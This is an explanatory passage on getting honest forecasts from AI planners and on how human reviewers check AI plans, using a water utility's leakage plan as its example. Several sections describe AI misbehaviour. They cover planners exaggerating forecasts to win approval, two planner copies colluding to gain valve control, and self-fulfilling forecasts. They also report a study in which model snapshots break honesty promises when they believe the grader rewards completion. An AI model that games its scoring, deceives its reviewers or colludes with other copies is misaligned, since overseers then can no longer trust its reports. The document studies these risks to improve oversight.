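So far, the forecaster has cared only about its pay, but a planner that prefers to control more valves also cares about what the utility decides. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, depending on the forecast chance of rain. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so benefits if the mayor chooses the hall. Boutilier proposes setting the payment so that it and the forecaster's gain from the decision add up to a strictly proper score. In effect, the mayor deducts the benefit of the banquet from the forecaster's pay.

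This remedy requires the mayor to know how much the forecaster would benefit. If the mayor has only a rough idea, Boutilier can limit how far the forecast will stray and how much the mayor will lose, but cannot ensure honesty. The limits are tighter if the penalty for inaccuracy is steep around the forecast at which the mayor would change venue. The remedy also does not deal with forecasts for untried schemes, because the mayor finds out whether it rained no matter where the ceremony is held.

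A planner may value approval itself, even if it has no stake in the step being reviewed. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that a sensible approval policy then gives the planner a reason to exaggerate. A reviewer who wants to separate good steps from bad ones needs approval to depend sharply on the forecast. A small exaggeration near the approval threshold can therefore win approval with little loss of accuracy.

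In the running example, a step is worth approving if its chance of success is at least 0.4. The proposer's penalty is the squared error of its forecast, and approval is worth 0.09 to it. If the head of operations approves every forecast of 0.4 or more, the proposer will report 0.4 for a step whose true chance is 0.2, because the lie adds only 0.04 to its expected penalty. Steps with a true chance as low as 0.1 get through. If the head of operations requires a forecast of at least 0.7, lying about a step with a true chance of 0.4 adds 0.3² = 0.09, exactly what approval is worth, and lying about a weaker step adds more.

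The higher bar therefore lets through the right steps. But the proposer now forecasts 0.7 for every step whose true chance is between 0.4 and 0.7, which will mislead an engineer who uses the forecasts to plan next year's budget. Deducting 0.09 from the proposer's score for each approval would restore honest forecasts but would not improve the choice of steps.

To set the bar, the head of operations has to know how much the proposer values approval relative to accuracy. If approval is worth more than 0.36, the proposer can gain by reporting a step with a 0.4 chance of success as certain, and no bar can separate the good steps from the bad. In the model, the penalty also applies whether or not the step goes ahead, so the utility would need a way to learn how refused steps would have turned out. The number of past results needed to detect exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size,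 so detecting an exaggeration of five percentage points takes on the order of 400 results.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's own remedy is to have at least two forecasters compete. Each receives its accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the utility towards a predictable scheme, because that makes the task easier for all of them by the same amount.

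Suppose two forecasters both know that the true chances are 0.5 for scheme A and 0.1 for scheme B, and the utility goes by the higher of their two forecasts for each scheme. If both report 0.05 for A, the utility chooses B and they tie. If one of them instead reports 0.5 for A, the utility chooses A. The honest forecaster's expected penalty is then 0.25 and its rival's is 0.4525, so the honest one comes out ahead by 0.2025. Overstating a scheme also backfires. If one forecaster reports 0.9 for B to get it chosen, its rival can report the true 0.1 and expect to come out ahead by 0.64.

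Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision maker gets the action they most prefer, along with honest forecasts for it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident. Forecasters have less incentive to be honest about rejected actions, since they gain nothing by lying about them but little by telling the truth. If the decision maker chooses at random among the actions they would find acceptable, forecasters do best by being honest about all of those, and the decision maker never has to risk a disastrous one. The decision maker can also handle a large set of options by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so twelve comparisons would be enough for the 4,096 versions of the leakage plan.

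The proofs assume that every forecaster has the true probabilities and maximizes only its own score. Two copies of a planner that both aim for control of more valves could still submit the same false forecast to get it. Their scores would cancel out, and both would gain control of the valves.

Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training took into account how each forecast affected the decision. Networks trained in the usual way became very accurate about the actions that were taken, but their forecasts across all actions improved at first and then got much worse. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With zero-sum training, both the forecasts and the results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. One version, which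 compared two forecasts from the same network, did this faster and more thoroughly than training in a setting where forecasts could not affect decisions. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in training, though only for small networks in an artificial setting.

### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

A forecast can also change the result of an action after the utility has chosen it. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. The forecast of an August shortage in the hill district is self-fulfilling, because the shortage happens when residents hear of it and fill their tanks.

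Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. In their example, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2

This equals p when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The newspaper would be right if it published any of these three forecasts, though depositors would much prefer 0.1. The table shows what the squared-error rule rewards.

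| Published forecast of a run | Actual probability of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The rule gives the same penalty to the accurate forecast that leaves the bank fairly safe and the accurate one that probably ruins it. It gives the lowest penalty to a forecast that a run is certain, which is inaccurate and also brings the run about. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no events, they can design rules that bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as they like if forecasts have limited influence on events, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

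One way to avoid the problem is to score only forecasts that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system in which a random draw determines whether each answer is hidden. If the answer is hidden, no person ever sees it, and an automatic system scores it once the result is known. Otherwise, the system shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer influences nobody, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer.

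They tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company due to make 6 would make 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not, because it was still predicting what profits would be if nobody saw its forecasts. With such a forecast for the August shortage, the utility would learn how much water the district would need if nobody panicked, and could decide separately what to announce.

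A counterfactual oracle can also forecast repair schemes, but only if the utility carries out some schemes without reading their forecasts. If a coin toss chooses between A and B whenever the draw hides the forecasts, the forecasts cannot affect the choice in any case that counts towards the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by lying about A. The utility still has to carry out B now and then, and it must keep the scoring system safe from tampering. It also must not ask another oracle the same question after hiding an answer, because the first oracle could then be predicting a world shaped by the second oracle's answer.

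Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its users believe to be safe. A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for persuasion, but people still read it and it may be self-fulfilling. The oracle must optimise only the reward for its current answer, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful message. Twelve yes-or-no answers about the leakage plan have 4,096 possible combinations. To keep the rewards separate, the utility would have to settle the reward for each answer before asking for the next, which could take months if the reward depends on leakage. A twelve-step plan with written explanations is far too long to count as low-bandwidth.

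### Whether language models pursue their score

The results about incentives all assume a forecaster that works out how its report will affect its reward and chooses the report that earns the most. These results include the theorems of Othman and Sandholm, Chen and colleagues, Boutilier, Oesterheld and Conitzer, Hudson, and Lovén and Tarkoma, as well as the claim that an oracle will answer honestly because only hidden answers earn a reward. Self-fulfilling forecasts can occur without such a forecaster, but only a forecaster that pursues its score would announce that a bank run is certain to lower its penalty.

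A language model's initial training gives it little reason to steer events, because it predicts text that already exists, which its predictions cannot change. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model makes each prediction as accurate as possible, without using early predictions to make later ones easier. It also lists other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues found that some training methods, such as repeatedly retraining a model on the results of its previous forecasts, lead to fixed points or close to them. A model trained this way would not forecast a bank run with certainty, but it could still settle on the accurate forecast of 90%.

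Hudson lists several ways a model could nevertheless come to steer events. It might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. It might learn from historical data to seek accuracy and then find, once in use, that it can influence results. Competition between suppliers could have the same effect even if no model reasons this way. If utilities buy the planner with the best record on steps that went ahead, planners that happen to guide their customers towards predictable steps will sell better.

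There is now direct evidence that some training makes language models pursue their reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents about its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its answers. Some copies were taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and others were taught the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. Copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the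 figures were 40% and 24%.

The gap between the two copies shows that their beliefs about the grader changed what they did, and its growth suggests that further training strengthened the effect. Højmark and colleagues stress that the effect depends on context. A model may reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation, and it can earn high rewards without any notion of reward. They tested coding and honesty tasks rather than forecasts. Language models may therefore fit the theory only partly, though more closely after heavy training on scored tasks. A planner that fits the theory will respond to what it believes its grader rewards. If its supplier trained it to win approval, a squared-error rule that the utility merely announces may have little effect.

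### True forecasts that still mislead

Some forecasts mislead even if the forecaster has no stake in how they are scored. Suppose step 7 moves the hill district's flow meter to a new chamber further along the main, with the forecast "night-time flow at the district meter falls by 11%". This comes true because the leaking stretch of pipe is now upstream of the meter, but the pipe leaks as much as before.

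Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. As Hubinger and colleagues retell it, an AI system predicts what a camera in a vault will show. The camera shows a diamond if the diamond is safe, but also if a thief has taken it and put a picture of it in front of the lens. Someone who picks the plan with the best predicted camera view may therefore pick one in which the diamond is stolen. The system may well represent the theft internally, since it has to model the vault to predict the picture. Christiano and colleagues wanted to extract this knowledge directly, and Hubinger and colleagues assumed that nobody had yet found out how.

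No scoring rule can solve this alone, because the utility must score forecasts against some record of what happened, and an accurate forecaster learns to predict the record. The way the utility asks for a plan can add to the problem. Hubinger and colleagues explain that a predictive model given an observation fills in whatever most probably led to it. A model asked to describe the year before reported leakage halved may describe a year of revised estimates, if that is how such falls usually happen. The utility can reduce the risk by scoring each forecast against several independent measurements, such as listening devices, pressure readings in homes and a few excavations, because a step that changes one meter's reading would leave the others unchanged.

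A forecast can also be accurate about the pipes but omit a more important risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem shows why paying the proposer in shares would not prevent this. Suppose step 5, which lowers the pressure at night, has a one in twenty chance of leaving the dialysis clinic without water. The proposer could report the chance as one in a thousand and lower its estimate of the water saved by enough to keep the step's expected value the same. Its expected pay would also stay the same, so it would have no incentive either to understate the risk to the clinic or to report it accurately.

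The methods of Chen and colleagues and of Hudson can reward honesty about the full range of outcomes, but only for outcomes named in the question. The question must also describe the action precisely. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what they would order. The forecaster can affect the result by predicting that the professor will not enjoy the meal, which can nudge them towards a cheap dish. "Lower the night-time pressure" leaves a similar gap if it omits where, by how much and between which hours.

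The head of operations should therefore decide what every forecast must cover before the proposer writes the plan. The list might include water saved, cost, road closures, and the number of homes and clinics that lose pressure. If the proposer has to give a figure for each item, it cannot leave out the unfavorable ones unnoticed. But if nobody at the utility knows that the clinic draws water all night, the list will omit the clinic too, so someone from the hill district should help write the list.

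## Reading a plan: what human reviewers catch and miss

Once the proposer has given a forecast for every item on the utility's list, the head of operations has twelve steps and several pages of figures to read. They have not yet asked a question, and the proposer has not revised anything. Researchers disagree about whether people could find the faults in a plan from a very capable AI system. Experiments with ordinary tasks show a more basic problem: people often overlook faults they could have found.

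### Whether anyone can check the plan

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, published on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argued that human checking could not make an AI system's plan safe if the plan were powerful enough to save the world. Such a plan would come from a system far more capable than its users, which searches through options that people never consider, and it would take effect in a world that people only partly understand. If the plan works because of something the system knows and people don't, people cannot use their own knowledge to predict everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky compared them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner. That person would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they have never heard of. He concluded that if people can foresee all the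 effects of a system's plans, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argued that in almost every area of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. Testing a computer chip, for example, takes far less skill than designing one. He also thought it unclear whether AI systems would understand many things that people don't, since their science might proceed much as human science does. He added that his main hopes for AI safety did not depend on winning this argument.

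In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) disagreed with Christiano because of his own experience with household goods. He expected that if he thoroughly researched any object in his home, he would usually find it worse than it needed to be in ways he had missed when buying it. For example, a badly placed screen makes people bend their necks, but they adjust without noticing and feel the pain only later. Manufacturers supply the qualities that buyers know how to check and have little reason to supply the others. Wentworth argued that a single quality people don't know how to check is enough to make delegation to an AI system unsafe, if safety depends on it. Some readers replied that he had attacked the wrong claim, because finding everything wrong with a chair may be hard but is still easier than building one.

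Christiano's comparison helps a utility decide whether to use a planner, since reading a plan takes less work than writing it. But to decide whether to approve a plan, the head of operations needs to know whether reading it will reveal the faults that matter. A reviewer can miss such a fault even when checking is ten times easier than planning. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found an honest mistake in it.

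In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is most optimistic about AI work that people can evaluate through experiments or mathematical proof. On this view, someone reviewing a plan should ask what evidence could settle whether each step works.

An engineer can quickly confirm from repair records and night-time flow readings that the listening devices in step 1 are going to the districts that leak most. For step 9, the engineer can calculate last year's leakage with the old estimate of household use and then with the new one, and the promised fall of three percentage points appears without any repairs. For step 7, which moves the hill district's flow meter, a map shows that the leaking pipe is on the far side of the new chamber. These checks are easy for anyone who thinks of making them. But the forecast "night-time flow at the district meter falls by 11%" gives a reader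 no reason to look at the map, so Wentworth's objection applies even to a step that can be checked against records.

Existing records can't show what the water pressure will be after step 5, so the engineer has to trust a hydraulic model, including its map of the pipes and its assumptions about who uses water at night. A trial on one street would replace some of this trust with measurements, but it wouldn't show the effect on the dialysis clinic unless the clinic were on that street. Step 4 lets the planner operate valves remotely. The engineer needs to know how it would use them in an emergency, but can't learn this from the records or the hydraulic model. Yudkowsky's worry therefore applies in part to an ordinary utility, even though none of the plan's twelve steps relies on unknown physics.

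*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the faults in an AI system's work may be harder to see than those in a colleague's. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but its reasons also apply to plans. One reason is that selecting for reviewers' approval leaves mostly the mistakes they miss. Another is that AI systems make mistakes that people would not. In one example, a system writes a test for scheming and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A head of operations who has spent years correcting junior engineers may look only for the kinds of mistakes junior engineers make.

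Bowkis and colleagues add that correct findings can support a wrong conclusion if a reader treats them as independent when they are not. The forecasts for all twelve steps may come from the same hydraulic model. If its map is out of date, many of the forecasts will be wrong together, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### An experiment with everyday plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans that require no special knowledge. The study recruited 347 people online to work with an AI assistant on six simulated tasks, and analysed the results of 248 after excluding those who failed attention checks or produced mostly low-quality plans. For each task, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment. Its plans were flawed for exchanging currency, paying a credit card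 bill and booking a television repair, and sound for setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

Participants in two of the experiment's four groups could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan, while those in the other two had to accept it as written. In each pair, one group then approved or corrected every action as the assistant carried out the plan, and the other let the assistant run by itself. Participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. He and colleagues rated each plan from 1 to 5, and counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower.

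| | No involvement | Checked actions only | Edited plan only | Edited plan and checked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Average plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Tasks with a correct outcome | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Half of the original plans were sound, so a participant who trusted every plan would have scored 50% for calibrated trust. Most people came close to doing this. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and the group, and 81% to 97% trusted each sound one. Across the whole experiment, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

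Editing helped only slightly with the currency task, even though a tutorial had explained that the assistant could carry out only one action per step. The customer had asked for two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step. No participant who had to accept this plan got the right outcome, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. Editing also raised the plan's average quality from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4.

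Editing made four of the other five plans significantly worse, including all three that were sound to begin with. The alarm plan declined most. Its quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the share of correct outcomes fell from 95% and 89% without editing to 75% and 82% with it. Participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the add and split buttons combined, and deleting a step can remove necessary details. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how able the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. He and colleagues had given people a way to intervene, but people who cannot tell a flawed plan from a sound one will edit both.

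Checking the actions was clearly useful only for the trip to Japan. The plan for that task was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that broke the customer's conditions. Checking raised the share of correct outcomes from 6% to 23% when nobody had edited the plan, and from 3% to 22% when people had. Across the tasks, about a third of the top-rated plans led to a wrong outcome, usually because the assistant filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. A head of operations who correctly approves "lower the night-time pressure" may likewise find that the planner has lowered it in the wrong district.

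Participants who edited plans reported significantly more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who checked actions reported more effort. Editing also significantly lowered people's confidence in the plan, and checking lowered their confidence in how the assistant carried it out. This lower confidence did not help them judge the final outcome. When He and colleagues excluded the cases in which editing had damaged the plan, participants' trust in the outcome was calibrated about 65% of the time in every group. Overall success did not differ significantly between the four groups.

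The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model several generations old, and a current planner would rarely merge two currency exchanges. The participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A head of operations knows the network and has far more to lose, but also has more pages to read and may have approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without scrutiny after many requests. Better planners will remove the crude faults first and leave the subtle ones. He et al. suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because they were neatly structured and covered most of what the customer had asked for. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, stronger planners will make the problem worse, because they write more convincing plans.

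### Whether explanations help

The head of operations could ask the proposer to justify each step. An experiment to test whether this helps has to count responses to right and wrong advice separately. If advice is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of it will improve their results, even if they are no better at spotting mistakes.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw photographs and specifications for 16 cars, along with advice from the language model GPT-5.1 that was right three-quarters of the time. Half the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice.

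Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of their participants, who had finished high school. Each participant saw eight answers from an AI model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation. One kind was the model's full reasoning, the long text it writes before it answers.

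| Experiment | What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| | Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

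In the car experiment, explanations made people accept more of the right advice but did not help them reject the wrong advice. Acceptance of wrong advice rose slightly, which could be due to chance. Overall accuracy improved because most of the advice was right. The most accurate group, which saw explanations and some further detail, judged 66.9% of the cars correctly, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice. When participants overruled the advice, they were wrong more than twice as often as they were right.

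The further detail was two separate assessments by the model, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. People followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed. Conflict between them did not change people's decisions, although Mishra and colleagues had expected it to make people more careful. The experimenters had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be right whether the assessments agreed or conflicted. Overall, showing the separate assessments raised acceptance of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. A leakage plan that cites both the flow data and the hydraulic model in support of step 5 could win approval in the same way, whether or not the two sources are independent.

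The exam experiment had more encouraging results for explanations that argue both sides. People who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw only the answer. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be chance. The result justifies trying two-sided explanations and measuring their effect, but not yet relying on them.

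Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation. People who found the full reasoning helpful judged 87% of the answers to be correct, though only half of all the answers were. Their accuracy was 56%, compared with 67% for those who found it unhelpful. If the utility's head of operations says the planner's explanations are clear and useful, that may mean only that they are persuasive.

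Explanations may do less harm if they direct readers to evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out passages from the sources and described how each one supported the verdict. In its fact-checking experiment, people who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which may report the same experiment, found that people who used the evidence itself tended to rely less on the system, while those who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. This is a correlation, and distrustful people may be more inclined to look at the evidence. *Show me the evidence* also warns that such explanations could be highly persuasive if a system picked its evidence selectively.

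For the leakage plan, the head of operations could require the planner to cite the records it relies on to justify each step and to include the best argument against the step. For step 9, the planner would then have to show the old and new estimates of household use and the survey behind the change, instead of just writing "improves data quality." Someone at the utility should read the records directly, since a planner that chooses which passages to quote also chooses which ones to leave out.

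### Letting a machine check the plan

If a plan is too complicated for people to read well, they could check something simpler and leave checking the plan to a machine. David Dalrymple proposed such a scheme under the name Open Agency Architecture and later called it Safeguarded AI. As *A list of core AI safety problems* (Dalrymple, 2023) describes it, people would check a *world model*, which describes in formal language how the relevant part of the world works, and a *specification*, which states what a plan must achieve and avoid. An AI system would then search for a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification within the world model. A small program that people had verified would check the proof. Dalrymple expected this to be easier than reading plans because scientific principles and requirements are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints.

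Bad luck can still cause a failure, so the proof shows only that the probability of failure is below a set limit. The utility's specification might require at least a 99% probability that every connection has enough pressure at every hour to supply a top floor. That includes the dialysis clinic's connection, even if nobody at the utility has heard of the clinic. The system also does not choose plans by how people react to them, so it does not select for approval. Dalrymple would show people simulated outcomes only to check whether the specification had left anything out.

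One reader doubted that the method could work even in principle, because a realistic world model has too many possible states to check. Grouping similar states makes the calculation manageable but less precise. Dalrymple replied that the resulting limits can still be valid, though they may be too loose to justify any plan. In that case the system would release nothing, which wastes effort but does no damage. He did not expect existing methods to scale well, and he considered the world model the hard part.

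The scheme still depends on people to judge whether the world model is true. If the model assumes that the clinic uses no more water at night than a house does, the clinic can run out of water even if the proof for step 5 is flawless. The utility could protect the clinic by entering a wide range of possible water use for each connection, but if the range is too wide, no reduction in pressure will pass. People also have to decide what the specification should mean, because the proof checker cannot determine what the utility wants. Step 9 passes if the specification requires lower reported leakage, but it contributes nothing if the specification requires less water to escape from the pipes.

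Another reader asked how a specification could forbid a plan that works by talking people into something wrong, since this seems to require a complete theory of human values. Dalrymple answered that the system may argue only that its plan meets the specification, not that the plan is good. The world model should also treat human decisions as largely unpredictable, so that a plan cannot depend on steering them. He acknowledged that this protection would fail if someone added a detailed model of how people respond to language. The system could then find a plan that succeeds because of what the residents of the hill district are told.

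Reviewers can spend longer on a world model and a specification than on a plan, because these change little from one plan to the next. Engineers and outside experts can study them for months before any proposer has a plan to get approved. Dalrymple expected AI systems to help write them, but wanted those assistants to be no smarter than people. If the utility let its planner write the world model, a false assumption could move from the plan into the model, where the proof would depend on it and fewer people might check for it.

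The utility could adopt part of this approach without proofs. Before asking for a plan, it could define leakage as the volume of water that escapes from the pipes and have its own engineers maintain a hydraulic model that the planner cannot change. The engineers would then run each step through the model. Moving a meter or revising an estimate doesn't affect the pipes, so the model would show no reduction in leakage for steps 7 and 9.

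## Questioning the AI: how many checks are enough

Running the plan through the engineers' hydraulic model would expose the problems in steps 7 and 9, but the head of operations will still have questions about the other ten steps. They could talk openly with the proposer until they feel convinced, or they could decide beforehand how many checks the plan has to pass, ask the proposer to support particular claims, and compare each answer with the utility's own records. The two transcripts might look much alike, but approval would mean that the head of operations felt convinced in the first case and that the plan passed the required number of checks in the second. The plan stays as submitted in both cases, because a proposer that can rewrite it after every objection raises further problems.

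### Talking until convinced

Suppose that an open conversation convinces the head of operations of 90% of sound plans and 80% of unsound ones. If half of all plans are sound, being convinced by a plan raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 53%. If the conversation convinced them of 5% of unsound plans instead, the probability would rise to 95%. Nobody at the utility knows how often an unsound plan would convince them, and a proposer that argues well can raise that rate.

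The AI adviser in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) was instructed to persuade participants of a fixed answer, correct or not, and never to change position. It was allowed to lie, and it was told to build rapport and respond to each person's doubts instead of repeating itself, in a conversation of up to five minutes. A participant who asked such an adviser more questions would only get more replies favouring the same answer, whether or not it was true.

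Current models are good at persuading people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments that randomly matched people with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which, and the AI systems persuaded more effectively. Those conversations were meant to persuade, unlike an honest review. But a reviewer who approves a plan only because they feel convinced has no protection if the AI proposing it tries to persuade them, or if its training rewarded persuasive answers.

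### Checks with a known chance of failing

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the reviewer's sense of conviction with a count of passed checks. The idea comes from computer science, where an *interactive proof* lets a powerful but untrusted program convince a much weaker one that a claim is true by answering its questions. Here the AI proposing the plan is the powerful party and the human reviewer is the weak one.

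The example is a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. Before the dialogue begins, the organiser breaks this claim into a complete list of requirements, such as "Lee's two sessions do not overlap". The AI system's answers therefore cannot change the list. The schedule and the records of who is available also stay fixed.

In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random and asks the AI system for the relevant records and a comparison of the times. The check passes only if the cited records match the originals and the requirement holds. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the check fails whatever explanation the AI system gives. One failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organiser can also ask for clarification. The answer may help them decide where to look next, but it doesn't count as evidence. If the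 organiser runs out of rounds before collecting enough evidence, they also reject the claim, even though nobody has shown it to be false.

To measure the evidence, let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly. If the list has J requirements and a false claim breaks at least one, then q = 1 − 1/J. Let c be the lowest chance that the reviewer does carry out a check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every botched check, so its chance of passing a round is at most

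q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The reviewer keeps an evidence value M, which starts at 1. Each passed check raises M by dividing it by q̄, and a failed check sets it to zero. The reviewer approves when M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance they will accept of approving a false claim. If δ is 5%, M has to reach 20.

This rule keeps false approvals below the limit because of how M behaves when the claim is false. In each round, M rises to M/q̄ with a probability of at most q̄ and otherwise falls to zero. Its expected value after the round is therefore at most

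q̄ × M/q̄ = M

M behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is at best fair. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20, because a higher chance would let them end up with more than 1 on average. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to prove that the chance of ever approving a false claim is at most δ, even if the proposer has unlimited computing power and adapts every answer to the conversation so far. The reviewer need not fix the number of rounds in advance.

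A head of operations who becomes suspicious of one step will want to pursue it rather than keep drawing at random. The proof still holds if a fixed share of rounds uses random draws and the proposer cannot tell which rounds those are. Each passed check then provides less evidence, because questions that follow a hunch don't count in the proof. If half the rounds are random, the reviewer needs about twice as many passes.

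For a true claim, the proposer must also do its part by supplying an answer that is truthful, complete and possible to check. If it does so with probability at least a in each round, and reaching the threshold takes K passed checks, the chance of approving a true claim is at least

(a × c)ᴷ

*Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the bounds from an earlier, idealised version of the theory. In that version, each extra round raises the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim and lowers the chance of accepting a false one. But if the reviewer can make mistakes and a single failure means rejection, each extra round also adds another chance to reject a true claim.

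The proofs take q, a and c as given. The value of q can come from the structure of the task, as it does for random draws from a complete list. The value of c is much harder to justify, because it has to hold at every point in the conversation and against every possible proposer, including one whose answers are accurate but laid out so that people misread them. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate from a test with volunteers would not establish that c holds in all these cases.

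### Why a longer review cuts both ways

Suppose the head of operations writes twenty requirements for the leakage plan. One is that no step changes how the utility calculates leakage, and step 9 breaks it. Another is that no step moves a meter past a known leak, and step 7 breaks that one. A third is that every clinic keeps enough pressure at night. The claim under review is that the plan meets all twenty requirements. If the plan fails any of them, the head of operations wants at most a 5% chance of approving it.

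An unsound plan might break only one requirement, so q = 0.95. With perfect checking, each pass divides M by 0.95. M is 19.6 after 58 passes and 20.6 after 59, so the head of operations needs 59 passes. A sound plan with an honest, reliable proposer is then certain to be approved.

If the head of operations carries out 99% of checks correctly, q̄ = 1 − 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.9505, and they need 60 passes, one more than with perfect checking. A sound plan is guaranteed approval only if they carry out all 60 checks correctly, so its guaranteed chance of approval is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If they carry out 90% correctly, q̄ = 0.955, they need 66 passes, and the guaranteed chance falls to 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.1%. The review still keeps false approvals below 5%, but it could reject almost every plan, including sound ones.

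These guarantees are for the worst case, in which every mistake by the reviewer turns a pass into a failure. A reviewer who looks at the wrong line of a record may still write "pass", so sound plans would probably be approved more than 55% of the time. Approval would be less likely if the proposer sometimes cited the wrong record. If its answers were adequate only 99% of the time, the guarantee would fall to about 30%. Even with a perfectly reliable proposer, the reviewer could make only about one mistake in 560 checks to guarantee a sound plan a 90% chance of approval.

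With only twenty requirements, the head of operations can take the simpler option of checking each one once. If the plan breaks a requirement, it can then be approved only if the reviewer gets that check wrong.

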